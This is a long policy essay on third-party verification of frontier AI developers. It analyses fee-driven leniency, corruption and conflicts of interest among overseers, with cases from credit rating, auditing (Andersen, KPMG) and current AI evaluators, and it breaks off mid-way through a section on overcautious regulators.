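In this invented example of a market with few buyers, only five developers are large enough to need a verifier, and one verifier has two of them as clients. Each client pays it $20 million a year, of which $5 million is profit, and would normally stay for six years, so each is worth $30 million in profit. If the verifier loses its licence, it loses both clients.

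Strictness then costs the verifier $12 million on average (40 percent of $30 million), while leniency costs it $6 million (10 percent of $60 million). So the verifier does better by being lenient unless the licensing body catches leniency at least 20 percent of the time.

A verifier with more clients has more to lose. If all its clients are worth the same, it profits from being lenient towards one of them whenever p is less than q divided by the number of clients.

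| Number of equal clients | One client's share of revenue | Chance of detection needed to deter leniency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 percent | 40 percent |
| 2 | 50 percent | 20 percent |
| 5 | 20 percent | 8 percent |
| 40 | 2.5 percent | 1 percent |

A verifier with 40 clients could go easy on all of them, but the licensing body would then have 40 chances to catch it.

The chance of detection could be very low if the licensing body checks a verifier's work only after something goes wrong. Suppose a careless approval has a 2 percent chance of leading to a disaster within the six years, and investigators would trace half of such disasters back to the verifier. Then p, the chance of detection, is 1 percent, and leniency costs the verifier with two clients only $600,000 on average. The penalty needed to deter leniency would be $1.2 billion, which is 20 times everything the verifier stands to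 lose, and a fine can't take more from a company than it has.

The inequality leaves out the money saved by careless work and the new clients that a name for leniency can attract, so the temptation may be greater than these figures suggest. It also leaves out honesty, and many inspectors would report the weakness whatever the consequences for them. The inequality does show the direction and rough size of a verifier's financial incentive. It also shows why some reformers want a public body to assign verifiers at random and pay them from a common fund, since a developer could then do little to punish a strict verifier and q would fall almost to zero.

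### Why competition can make it worse

The competition that Hadfield, Clark and Ball want between verifiers would also give an unhappy developer other verifiers to switch to, which raises q, and it would divide the same few developers among more verifiers. A single verifier for all five developers would have no rival to lose them to. With five verifiers and one client each, every verifier would depend on its client for all its revenue.

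A verifier would win more clients by being lenient than by lowering its fee. A $20 million fee is only 0.4 percent of the revenue of a developer that earns $5 billion a year, and a three-month delay to an important model could easily cost the developer more.

Hadfield and Clark accept that private regulators might help their clients cheat. They reply mainly that the government could revoke a careless regulator's licence. They also expect regulators to watch one another and perhaps expose a rival that is cheating to win business. They think government would have an easier job too, since it might oversee five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

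That last advantage disappears at the frontier of AI, where the licensing body might have as many verifiers to watch as there are large developers. Hadfield and Clark warn that two or three companies would be too few to sustain a competitive market of regulators. They suggest limiting each regulator's market share and making it easier for companies to switch regulators. Easier switching would strengthen competition, but also make a company's threat to leave its regulator more credible.

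Ball relies on the rule that if a verifier loses its licence, all its clients lose their safe harbour. This gives developers some reason to prefer a careful verifier, but not much if revocation is unlikely. A developer that puts the chance of revocation at 1 percent will accept the risk for any benefit worth more than 1 percent of the safe harbour's value. The FRONTIER Act offers no safe harbour, so a developer whose verifier lost its licence would lose little more than the time it takes to hire another. Ball also suggests making verifiers' staff sell their shares in developers, but the verifier itself would still depend on developers' fees.

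Ball's better argument is about reputation. Developers hope to sell AI services to large companies, including some in heavily regulated industries, and these customers may want a certificate they can trust. If customers can tell a strict verifier from a lax one, a developer might choose the strict one to win their business. Credit-rating agencies relied on the same argument for decades, and researchers have been able to test it.

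### What happened when borrowers began to pay for ratings

Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to default. They once charged the investors who used the ratings, but in the early 1970s they began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Becker and Milbourn (2011) point out in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* that this change coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying, which made it hard to stop investors from sharing ratings they had bought. AI verifiers would have a similar problem, because the public would benefit from their work but would be hard to charge for it.

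Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P did. Once S&P charged them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in the economy cannot explain why the difference disappeared, because Moody's was rating the same bonds.

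S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average. That reduced the interest on a typical bond by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, saving the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. Jiang and colleagues found the rise only among bonds that probably brought S&P higher fees or had lower credit quality. This fits the inequality, since S&P had more to gain from pleasing a client that paid more, and a weaker borrower had more reason to press for a better rating.

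Higher ratings can still be accurate, though. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that after the change, agencies that charged issuers became better and quicker at predicting defaults than agencies that charged investors. This may be because a paying client gives its inspector more information. According to Becker and Milbourn, agencies take account of a company's private information only when the company pays them. S&P may have raised some ratings because it learned good news about the borrowers, and others because it gave in to them.

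An AI verifier needs private information even more than a rating agency does, but the law can require the developer to share it without also having the developer pay the verifier. The FRONTIER Act could require the same access if someone else paid.

If someone other than the inspected company paid the inspector, that payer might have biases too. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which raters paid by investors favoured their clients' positions, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors. If safety campaigners paid AI verifiers, they might push them in the opposite direction from developers. Inspectors are safest from such pressure when the payer has no stake in the result, but such payers are hard to find.

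### Shopping and catering before the 2008 crisis

Jiang and colleagues found a modest effect. Agencies went much further when they rated collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. A CDO pools many debts, often including mortgage securities, and sells the income from them in layers called tranches. Losses fall on the lowest tranche first, so the top tranche can be fairly safe even when the debts are not. The investment banks that assembled CDOs wanted as much of each one as possible rated AAA.

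Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. They compared the share of each CDO that one large agency rated AAA with the share the agency's own statistical model recommended. The actual share was 12.1 percentage points larger on average, and 84 percent of the agency's adjustments were upward. The increases were largest for the CDOs with the smallest recommended AAA shares. The agency raised the AAA share from 42.6 to 69.4 percent in the lowest fifth and made almost no adjustment in the highest.

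Griffin and Tang found that good reasons for an agency to overrule its model, such as a CDO having an experienced manager or insurance, did not explain the adjustments. They also found that CDOs with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely. They estimate that if the agency had followed its model and its own default standards, the average AAA tranche would have been rated BBB, the lowest investment-grade category. The 916 CDOs would then have been worth about $86 billion less.

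It is harder to prove that the agency did this to keep its clients. Griffin and Tang acknowledge that the Securities and Exchange Commission examined more than two million emails and found little direct evidence of misconduct beyond a few embarrassing ones. A licensing body that looked only for incriminating messages could likewise miss a lenient verifier. Griffin and Tang found the pattern because they could compare the ratings with the earlier output of the agency's model.

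The investment banks could pressure the rating agencies. They had free access to the agencies' rating software, so they usually knew what rating the model would produce before they asked for one. If an agency disappointed them, they could pay a small fee to break the contract and use another agency's rating. Eric Kolchinsky, who had managed a team at Moody's, told the official inquiry into the crisis that he had refused just one particularly questionable deal. The banker took it to another agency and got the AAA ratings.

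This is the rating market's version of verifier shopping, which can work in two ways. Each inspector may keep to its own honest standard while the client picks the result it likes best. Or inspectors may relax their standards because they expect the client to shop, which economists call catering. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) examines which of these happened with CDOs.

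If the agencies had kept to their standards, a tranche rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P should have been safer than a tranche rated AAA by only one, because it had passed two tests. Among 2,790 CDOs, the tranches with two ratings did worse. For 716 of them, Griffin and colleagues could also see the assumptions each agency used in its model. The two agencies' estimates of how likely the debts were to default differed by 30 percent on average, yet the agencies nearly always agreed on the final rating because they adjusted their results. When Moody's model allowed a AAA tranche ten percent larger than S&P's model did, S&P raised its own result by about seven percent. Moody's also moved towards S&P when S&P's assumptions were more generous, but only half as much.

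Griffin and colleagues conclude that the agencies were catering. This weakens Hadfield and Clark's hope that rivals will expose each other, because an agency whose competitor was more generous had more to gain from matching it than from complaining. Catering also limits what disclosure can do, because even if developers had to reveal every verifier they approached, outsiders could discount a result that came from shopping around but could not correct for a standard that every verifier had already lowered.

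Some researchers think who paid for ratings was not the main problem. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* puts more of the blame on regulators, who had tied banks' capital requirements to the ratings of the bonds they owned. Many buyers therefore wanted a high rating for its legal effect and had less reason to demand an accurate one. Hadfield and Clark blame the lack of oversight, since the law shielded agencies from liability for their errors and no government body formally supervised them. Both explanations fit the evidence on catering, and both apply to AI. A safe harbour gives a certificate legal value even if the verifier was careless, and the FRONTIER Act would protect verifiers from most lawsuits.

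### Whether more competitors meant more leniency

The CDO studies show that agencies respond to each other, but not what happens when a market becomes more competitive. Becker and Milbourn studied that using the growth of a third agency, Fitch. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Fitch grew much faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could test whether Moody's and S&P behaved differently where they faced more competition.

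They found that where Fitch had a larger share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings were less closely related to the interest investors demanded. The ratings also predicted defaults less accurately. Where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies it rated investment grade, compared with only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch's share was high.

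Ordinary rating shopping cannot explain this, because Moody's and S&P rated essentially every public corporate bond in the United States whether or not the issuer paid. Becker and Milbourn think reputation explains it. A strict agency gives up some business today but profits later from being trusted. If competition reduces that future profit, the agency has less reason to be honest. They conclude that reputation seems to work best when competition is modest.

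Bae, Kang and Wang dispute the result in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015). They suspected that Fitch had grown in industries that differed in ways Becker and Milbourn had not measured. After controlling for such differences, they found no relation between Fitch's market share and the ratings companies received. This seriously challenges the claim that competition inflated corporate ratings, but it does not settle how well the ratings predicted default.

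Studies of other kinds of ratings also have mixed results. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016, reports that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. It also reports that regulatory pressure weakened the tendency to inflate ratings. Becker and Milbourn cite a study of insurance in which ratings became more informative after S&P entered a market that previously had only one rating agency. Competition between raters therefore has no single effect, so we can't assume it will make AI verifiers either strict or lax.

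The evidence from vehicle inspection points more clearly to leniency. Many American states require drivers to have their cars' exhaust tested, and private firms compete to do the testing in 27 states, according to Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*. An inspector who wants to help a customer can retest a borderline car until it seems to pass, test a cleaner car in its place, or divert the exhaust from the equipment.

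*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors passed cars at higher rates. They were also more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed, which gave them a motive to pass more cars. Bennett and colleagues argue that competition is especially likely to have this effect when firms cannot compete freely on price. AI verifiers could be in a similar position even without price controls, because their fees would matter so little to the largest developers.

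These inspectors had many customers, and none of them could threaten to take away half of the firm's revenue. By the inequality, a small risk of punishment should have kept the inspectors honest. They were often dishonest anyway, which suggests that they thought the risk was close to zero. Spreading a verifier's income across more clients would therefore help only if someone also checked the verifier's work.

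### Bank examiners whom the bank did not choose

According to LawAI, Ball likens private governance to bank supervision. The comparison has some appeal because bank examiners see confidential records, return regularly and use a lot of judgement. But they work for public agencies, and a bank cannot replace them as easily as a developer could replace its verifier.

After a change in American law in 1994, many state-chartered banks began to alternate between state and federal examiners every 12 or 18 months, which made it possible to compare the two sets of examiners at the same banks. Both applied the same rules and scored each bank on its capital, loans, management and other aspects of its health. The schedule was fixed in advance, so federal examiners were no more likely to arrive when a bank was in trouble.

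*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) found that federal examiners lowered banks' scores almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners then partly reversed this by raising scores more often. The gap was largest for the management score, where examiners have the most room for judgement. The study covered 1996 to 2010 and left out banks with $10 billion or more in assets, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, so its findings may apply less to the largest banks.

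The leniency seems to have done harm. States whose examiners were softer than federal examiners had more bank failures, and more of their banks were unable to repay the government money they received in the financial crisis. Banks with a large gap between their state and federal scores were also more likely to fail later. Softer examiners may simply have worked in states with weaker banks, but that would not explain why two examiners gave the same bank different scores.

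Agarwal and colleagues looked for signs that state examiners were hoping for jobs in banking and found none. The examiners were more lenient when local unemployment was high, apparently because they did not want to damage the local economy. They were also more lenient when their agencies had less money and fewer skilled staff, which left some without the means to do a thorough job.

This suggests that leniency doesn't come only from who pays the inspector. A bank could not choose which examiner came in a given year, yet some examiners were still too lenient. A state that licensed AI verifiers might similarly worry about driving away a large local employer, and a national licensing body might worry about its country falling behind others. Taking the choice of verifier away from developers would remove one source of leniency but not these others.

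Over the longer term, banks did have some choice of supervisor, because they could switch between state and national charters. JPMorgan Chase did this twice during the study period. Agarwal and colleagues also found that the gap between state and federal examiners was related to banks' decisions about which states to enter. Even public regulators can face something like verifier shopping if companies can move between them.

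### How AI differs

Frontier AI has far fewer clients than vehicle inspection or corporate bonds, so each client is more valuable and its threat to leave is more powerful. But a small market is also easier to watch. If one of five large developers dismissed its verifier a month after a critical report, the licensing body would almost certainly notice and could ask why, whereas a motorist who tries a second garage attracts no attention. The market might even have room for only one verifier, which would remove the threat to leave but bring back the problems of a single regulator that Hadfield, Clark and Ball wanted to avoid.

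Because AI disasters are rare, a clean record is little evidence that a verifier was careful, and this mostly favours leniency. Credit ratings have a similar problem, since agencies often rate bonds 10 or 20 years before they mature. Becker and Milbourn contrast this with the market for stock analysts, where one study found that competition had good effects. Analysts make short-term forecasts that investors can soon check, and the investors who use the research indirectly pay for it.

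A catastrophe would attract a far more thorough investigation than a single bond default, and fear of that might make some verifiers careful. But an investigation afterwards would do little for the victims, and the verifier may not have enough money to compensate them. The licensing body would learn more from smaller failures. The incident reports that the FRONTIER Act would require might reveal some of these, if developers report honestly.

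The results of AI tests are also hard to check, because experts disagree about what a test shows and how much risk is acceptable. Fortune (2026) notes that the organisations building the models currently decide what counts as passing, so outsiders cannot tell a developer with excellent safety practices from a mediocre one. Verifiers would make part of that decision, but they would still have considerable discretion, which they could use to favour a client. Inspectors in other fields had similar discretion when they relied on judgement. Rating agencies could justify a larger AAA tranche because nobody knew the true risk, and state bank examiners were most generous when judging management.

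In one respect, though, a lenient AI verifier should be easier to catch. A model is a computer file, so a second team can run the same tests on exactly the same version and compare the results, whereas a bank changes between examinations and a car can be repaired after its inspection. Somebody must preserve the version that the verifier tested, however, because developers change their models often. Ball reports that small updates already arrive almost weekly.

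## Corruption and undisclosed ties inside private overseers

A verifier that depends on a client's fee can become lenient without anyone on its staff deciding to be dishonest. Corruption requires someone to knowingly trade a finding, a secret or a favour for something of value. Griffin and Tang could not show that this had happened at the rating agency they studied. An analyst who privately thought a bond was bad but rated it AAA to keep a bank's business would have been corrupt, even if no cash changed hands.

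Fee dependence and corruption also need different remedies. Paying verifiers from a common fund would reduce the influence of fees, but a developer could still bribe an assessor or offer one a job.

### What a verifier has to trade

| What changes hands | When it is corrupt | When it is only a conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Money for a result | A developer secretly pays for a favourable finding | The contract openly includes a bonus if the model passes |
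| A side contract | The developer buys software or advice in return for a mild report | The verifier sells both services and keeps them apart |
| Shares in the developer | An assessor hides a danger to protect the share price | The assessor owns shares but reports what the tests found |
| A job | An assessor softens a report in return for an offer | The assessor is discussing a job while working on the report |
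| Free computing or early access to models | The verifier gives up a finding to keep the access | The verifier needs the access and knows the developer can end it |
| Confidential results | An assessor sells them or bets on them | An assessor who knows them owns related investments |

Outsiders can often see a conflict of interest, but corruption depends on intent, so proving it usually takes an email, a recording or a confession.

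More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on how outside evaluators should work inside AI companies. They want to bar developers from owning or governing the evaluating organisation, having other significant business with it, or making any reward depend on what it finds.

Free access is harder to rule out because nobody can test an unreleased model without access. But developers also give evaluators free use of models that the evaluators would otherwise have to pay for in their own research. Barnes, the founder of the evaluation nonprofit METR, has listed this free use among the organisation's conflicting incentives. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), developers can also substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published.

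Confidential results are valuable even to people who do not want to help a developer. An assessor who knew that a model had failed its tests could bet on a late release. In describing its confidentiality rules, METR (2026) warns staff against forecasting on public prediction markets on topics where they may have inside knowledge.

### Which of these are crimes

The main US federal bribery statute applies to public officials, a term that includes anyone acting for a federal agency in an official function. In *Dixson v. United States* (1984), the Supreme Court applied it to two managers of a private nonprofit in Peoria, Illinois, who had demanded kickbacks from contractors while distributing federal housing money. A prosecutor could argue that a licensed AI verifier is in a similar position because it performs duties that federal law assigns. But the managers in Peoria were handing out public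 money, whereas a developer would hire and pay its verifier, so it is hard to predict how a court would decide.

If the statute did not apply, prosecutors could turn to laws against commercial bribery, the bribery of private employees. Congress has outlawed it in particular industries, such as banking, but has never passed a general ban, which leaves much to state law. State laws typically make it a crime to pay an employee, without the employer's consent, to influence how they do their job. That would cover a developer that paid an assessor $50,000 without the verifier's knowledge. These laws are harder to apply when the verifier's owners take the money themselves, because the laws treat the employer as the victim.

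Prosecutors can also use fraud statutes, but the Supreme Court narrowed one of the most useful in 2010, in an appeal by Jeffrey Skilling, the former chief executive of Enron. It held that the crime of depriving someone of "honest services" covers only bribes and kickbacks, not hidden conflicts of interest. An assessor who concealed shares in a developer might break a contract or a licence condition without committing this crime.

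Federal employees generally commit a crime if they work on a matter that affects a company they own shares in or are negotiating a job with. This rule does not apply to private assessors unless a statute extends it to them. The gap is smaller in Britain because the Bribery Act 2010 covers private business wherever people expect someone to act impartially or in good faith.

An assessor who stole a developer's trade secrets, or traded the developer's shares on confidential findings, could go to prison even if they were not a public official. American law therefore protects developers and investors from a corrupt assessor more clearly than it protects the public. The FRONTIER Act would also prevent people who lost property in a catastrophe but suffered no injury from suing the verifier, even if it had taken a bribe.

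### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, and Enron, an energy trading company, was among its biggest clients. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million to audit its accounts and $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron was using partnerships to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. A committee of Enron's board later found that Andersen had billed $5.7 million, on top of its audit fees, for advice on some of the partnership deals it was auditing.

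In February 2001, a group of Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, and whether fees that might reach $100 million a year would make the firm look less than independent. They kept Enron. A few weeks later, after Enron complained about Carl Bass, an internal Andersen expert who had objected to some of Enron's accounting, Andersen removed him from any role in the audit.

David Duncan, the partner in charge of Andersen's Enron account, had much more to lose than the firm did. Enron supplied less than 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, which should have made the firm hard to tempt. A verifier with 40 clients could be just as vulnerable if it let one person's career depend on one developer.

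In October 2001 Enron announced a $1 billion charge against its earnings, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, asked it for documents. An Andersen lawyer reminded the Enron team to follow the firm's policy on keeping and discarding files. On 23 October Duncan told the team to comply, and staff destroyed large quantities of paper and electronic records over the next two weeks. The SEC served Andersen with a subpoena on 8 November. The next day Duncan's secretary told the staff to stop shredding. Enron went bankrupt in December.

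Duncan pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice and testified against the firm. In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of corruptly persuading its staff to keep documents from an official proceeding, and the judge later fined it $500,000. Clients had been leaving since the indictment, and Andersen stopped auditing public companies that August.

In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed Andersen's conviction. The trial judge had told jurors they could convict even if Andersen honestly believed it was acting lawfully, and had not required them to find that the firm had any particular proceeding in mind. Prosecutors chose not to retry the firm, although the Court had not decided that it was innocent, and Duncan withdrew his guilty plea.

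Nobody proved that Andersen sold Enron a clean audit. The criminal case concerned only the destruction of documents, and the fees are evidence of a motive but not of a bargain. The case is therefore weaker evidence of corruption than its reputation suggests, but it is a good example of how an overseer with an ordinary conflict of interest may behave once investigators arrive. Congress had meanwhile made it a crime to destroy records to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that has not yet begun, so Andersen's defence would be much less useful to a verifier that shredded its test records today.

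### How KPMG obtained the inspectors' lists

Congress responded to Enron and other scandals by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors' work. The U.S. Department of Justice describes it as a nonprofit corporation overseen by the SEC. Brundage and colleagues want something similar for AI, an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation.

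The PCAOB inspects only a sample of each firm's audits. A firm that knows the sample in advance can tidy up the files for those audits and neglect the rest. KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, had done badly in inspections and wanted better results. It had begun hiring people from the PCAOB.

One of them was Brian Sweet, who joined KPMG in 2015 and brought confidential material with him. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Sweet gave the firm's leaders that year's inspection list at the request of David Middendorf, who ran the department responsible for audit quality. Sweet had also talked with Cynthia Holder, an inspections leader at the PCAOB, about jobs at KPMG. Holder stepped aside from KPMG matters while she applied, as conflict rules would suggest, but SEC Actions' *KPMG Partner, PCAOB Official Guilty Stealing Board Inspection Schedules* reports that she still sent Sweet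 information. KPMG hired her that summer.

Jeffrey Wada, who was still at the PCAOB, then passed Holder the 2016 list after learning that he would not get a promotion. According to a later SEC order, Middendorf and others then oversaw a programme to review and revise audit files after KPMG had issued its reports. The SEC also found that Wada leaked again in 2017 while seeking a job at KPMG.

The scheme ended when someone inside KPMG reported it in early 2017. KPMG told the regulators and dismissed several senior partners. In 2019 it agreed to pay the SEC $50 million in a settlement that also covered cheating by staff on internal training exams. BTW Media points out that the firm itself did not plead guilty to any crime.

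Prosecutors charged six people. Four pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted Middendorf and Wada of wire fraud and conspiracy to commit it. A judge sentenced Wada to nine months in prison and called him a "crucial" part of the scheme, according to Law360's *USA v. Middendorf et al*. Holder served eight months.

All of these convictions were later thrown out. Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property, and the trial court had accepted that the lists were property because the PCAOB had spent time and money making them. In December 2022 a federal appeals court ruled in an unrelated case, *United States v. Blaszczak*, that advance knowledge of a government agency's plans was not property. King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* explains that the government then conceded it had insufficient evidence against Middendorf and Wada, and the charges against them ended. Bloomberg Government's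 *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024) reports that by March 2024 the courts had also thrown out the convictions of the four people who had pleaded guilty.

Prosecutors had also charged Middendorf and Wada with conspiring to defraud the SEC, a charge that did not depend on the lists being property, but the jury acquitted them both. So six people took part in leaking or using an overseer's secrets and mostly did not dispute the basic facts, but none of them has a conviction for it.

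AI inspections could produce the same problem. If an official told a developer which of its models the licensing body planned to retest, or gave it the test questions, the developer could prepare only that model. Under *Blaszczak*, such information might not count as property, however much it helps someone cheat. A statute that criminalized the disclosure itself would avoid the question of whether the information is property.

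KPMG's case also shows that a firm can cheat without corrupting its entire overseer. Three employees were enough, and each either wanted a job at KPMG or already had one.

### Who pays today's AI evaluators

No one has publicly shown that a developer has corrupted an AI verifier. Criticism so far has concerned conflicts of interest, most of which the evaluators disclosed themselves. This is only mildly reassuring, because the organisations are young, no law yet requires regular inspections of them, and the KPMG scheme ran for two years until an insider reported it.

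METR and Apollo Research are the best-known private evaluators. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that both were among the four organisations that signed agreements in November 2026 to assess OpenAI from the inside. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, aims to shape auditing standards but does not conduct audits itself. The three organisations have quite different funding sources.

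| | METR | Apollo Research | AVERI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main income | Donations, plus a small contract with the European AI Office | Fees, private investment and some philanthropy | Donations |
| From developers | Free access and computing, but no payment | Payment at market rates for work it does for them | No reported company money, but gifts from some of their staff |

METR names many of its donors, including foundations, the British government's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. Barnes had earlier written that METR was open to such donations if they did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding.

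Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, which Apollo generally asks the parties it works for to provide. Apollo refuses payment that depends on the outcome, refuses separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from that company's evaluation. These rules deal well with bribes and shares, but Apollo still earns money from companies it may have to criticise.

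In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that may pursue a social mission as well as profit. It named its investors but not how much they had invested, and set up a separate team to sell software that monitors AI agents. It planned to sell first to companies at the forefront of building or using such agents. If a developer bought the software while Apollo was evaluating its models, Apollo would have a smaller version of Andersen's problem. Apollo has reserved a board seat for a director independent of the company and its funders, who is allowed to put the mission first. This might help if the evaluation and software businesses came into conflict.

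AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch in January 2026, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026). Its funders include the campaign group Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that could use audits to check its customers. Current and former employees of AI developers have also donated, but no executives have. AVERI does not sell findings, but it could still favour standards that suit its donors, who would probably want more auditing rather than less.

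### Personal ties

The criticism covers social ties as well as money. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to developers' employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it had to meet accountants' independence rules.

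Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, adds that one of the lead outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. By that account, he was not a board member while his spouse was investigating the company, but this does not establish when discussions about the seat began. Nothing in Curi's account suggests that the appointment was a reward.

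In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Citing the disclosures in METR's report, Bak-Coleman (2026) writes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The question on the AI Evaluator Forum's standard checklist covers only whether staff work for the developer at the time of the evaluation, so the answer was still "No". A federal employee in the same position would generally have had to step aside or risk prosecution.

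Anthropic also had the right to remove confidential information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It redacted most of the evidence that the assessment relied on most heavily, saying it wanted to avoid helping its competitors. METR could still state its overall conclusions about risk and say where they depended on redacted material. Each redaction may be justified, but readers cannot judge whether an evaluator with something to gain interpreted the evidence too favorably.

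Investments can also create ties between competitors. Bak-Coleman notes that Goodfire, another of OpenAI's new assessors, received an investment from Anthropic in 2025. If Anthropic still owns that stake, it has an interest in a company that is examining its rival. The public announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) describes a wider network in which wealthy investors in AI companies also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell, which is a fair question about public trust. But a job offer to the person writing the report seems much more worrying than a donor with shares in a developer, who does not control what an evaluator finds and may even want it to find problems.

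AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small, and that people from the leading developers are well suited to evaluating their models. Barnes similarly says METR has to compete with developers on pay for the same researchers. Hiring only people with no ties to developers would leave evaluators less able to tell when a developer was misleading them. This is a good reason to hire former employees, but not to let someone assess a company while discussing a job there.

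### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

The clearest example of an undisclosed tie in AI evaluation is OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, a benchmark that tests AI models on very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, introduced the benchmark in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of them, up from about 2 percent for earlier models. The public learned that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark the same day.

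A post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* set off the dispute in January 2025 by pointing out that many of the problem writers had not known who was paying. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then gave the details. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still preparing. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement publicly, and got it shortly before the o3 announcement.

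The contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor. Epoch acknowledged that it should have done so more systematically, and promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part.

A developer that has the answers to a test can train a model on them or use them to decide which version of the model to present. Epoch's staff said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and no evidence has emerged that it did. But nobody outside OpenAI could verify this, and people who read about o3's score in December did not know there was a reason to check. Withholding the 50 solutions was a better safeguard than the promise because it let Epoch test OpenAI's models on problems whose answers no developer had.

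Epoch went wrong by agreeing to keep its customer's identity secret while presenting the benchmark as an independent measure. Nothing in this account amounts to a bribe. Epoch needed money to build an expensive test, and OpenAI wanted a harder one than those available. Epoch could publish results for any company's model, including unflattering ones.

Epoch AI's *Funders* now lists every donation of $70,000 or more, with dates and amounts, including $22.7 million from the foundation Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Such a list might not have exposed the FrontierMath problem, because OpenAI was a customer, not a donor, and its access to the answers mattered more than its money.

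## Undue caution and the growth of rules

A verifier with honest staff and no ties to any developer can still do damage by asking for too much. It might hold back a model that would have helped people, or approve it but demand so much paperwork that the developer's safety staff have little time for safety work. Overseers grow too cautious because of how other people judge their mistakes, while rules pile up because adding one is easier than removing one.

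### Who gets the blame

Suppose a verifier approves a model that later helps someone release a dangerous virus. The victims can be identified, reporters will find the document the verifier signed, and Congress will hold hearings. Now suppose the verifier imposes a six-month delay on a harmless model that hospitals would have used to diagnose cancer earlier. Some patients die because of the delay, but their families never learn this, so nobody demands a hearing.

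Drug regulators know this problem well. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), complained in 1974 that he could not find a single congressional investigation into a failure to approve a drug, while hearings that criticised approvals were too frequent to count.

Overseers hear about delay when the people it harms know who they are. In October 1988 AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. Later that month the agency issued rules, already in preparation, to speed up treatments for life-threatening diseases. An AI developer also knows when an overseer is delaying it, and it can complain loudly. But it loses only its own profit, which may be small compared with what its would-be users lose.

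### When to release a model

Let p be the chance that a model causes a disaster, H the harm if it does, and B the benefit that society loses if an overseer holds back a model that would have been harmless. Releasing the model costs society p × H on average, and holding it back costs (1 − p) × B. Society therefore does better by releasing it when:

p < B ÷ (B + H)

An overseer looking after itself would use the same rule with different numbers. If it loses C for holding back a harmless model and L for approving a dangerous one, it will approve when:

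p < C ÷ (C + L)

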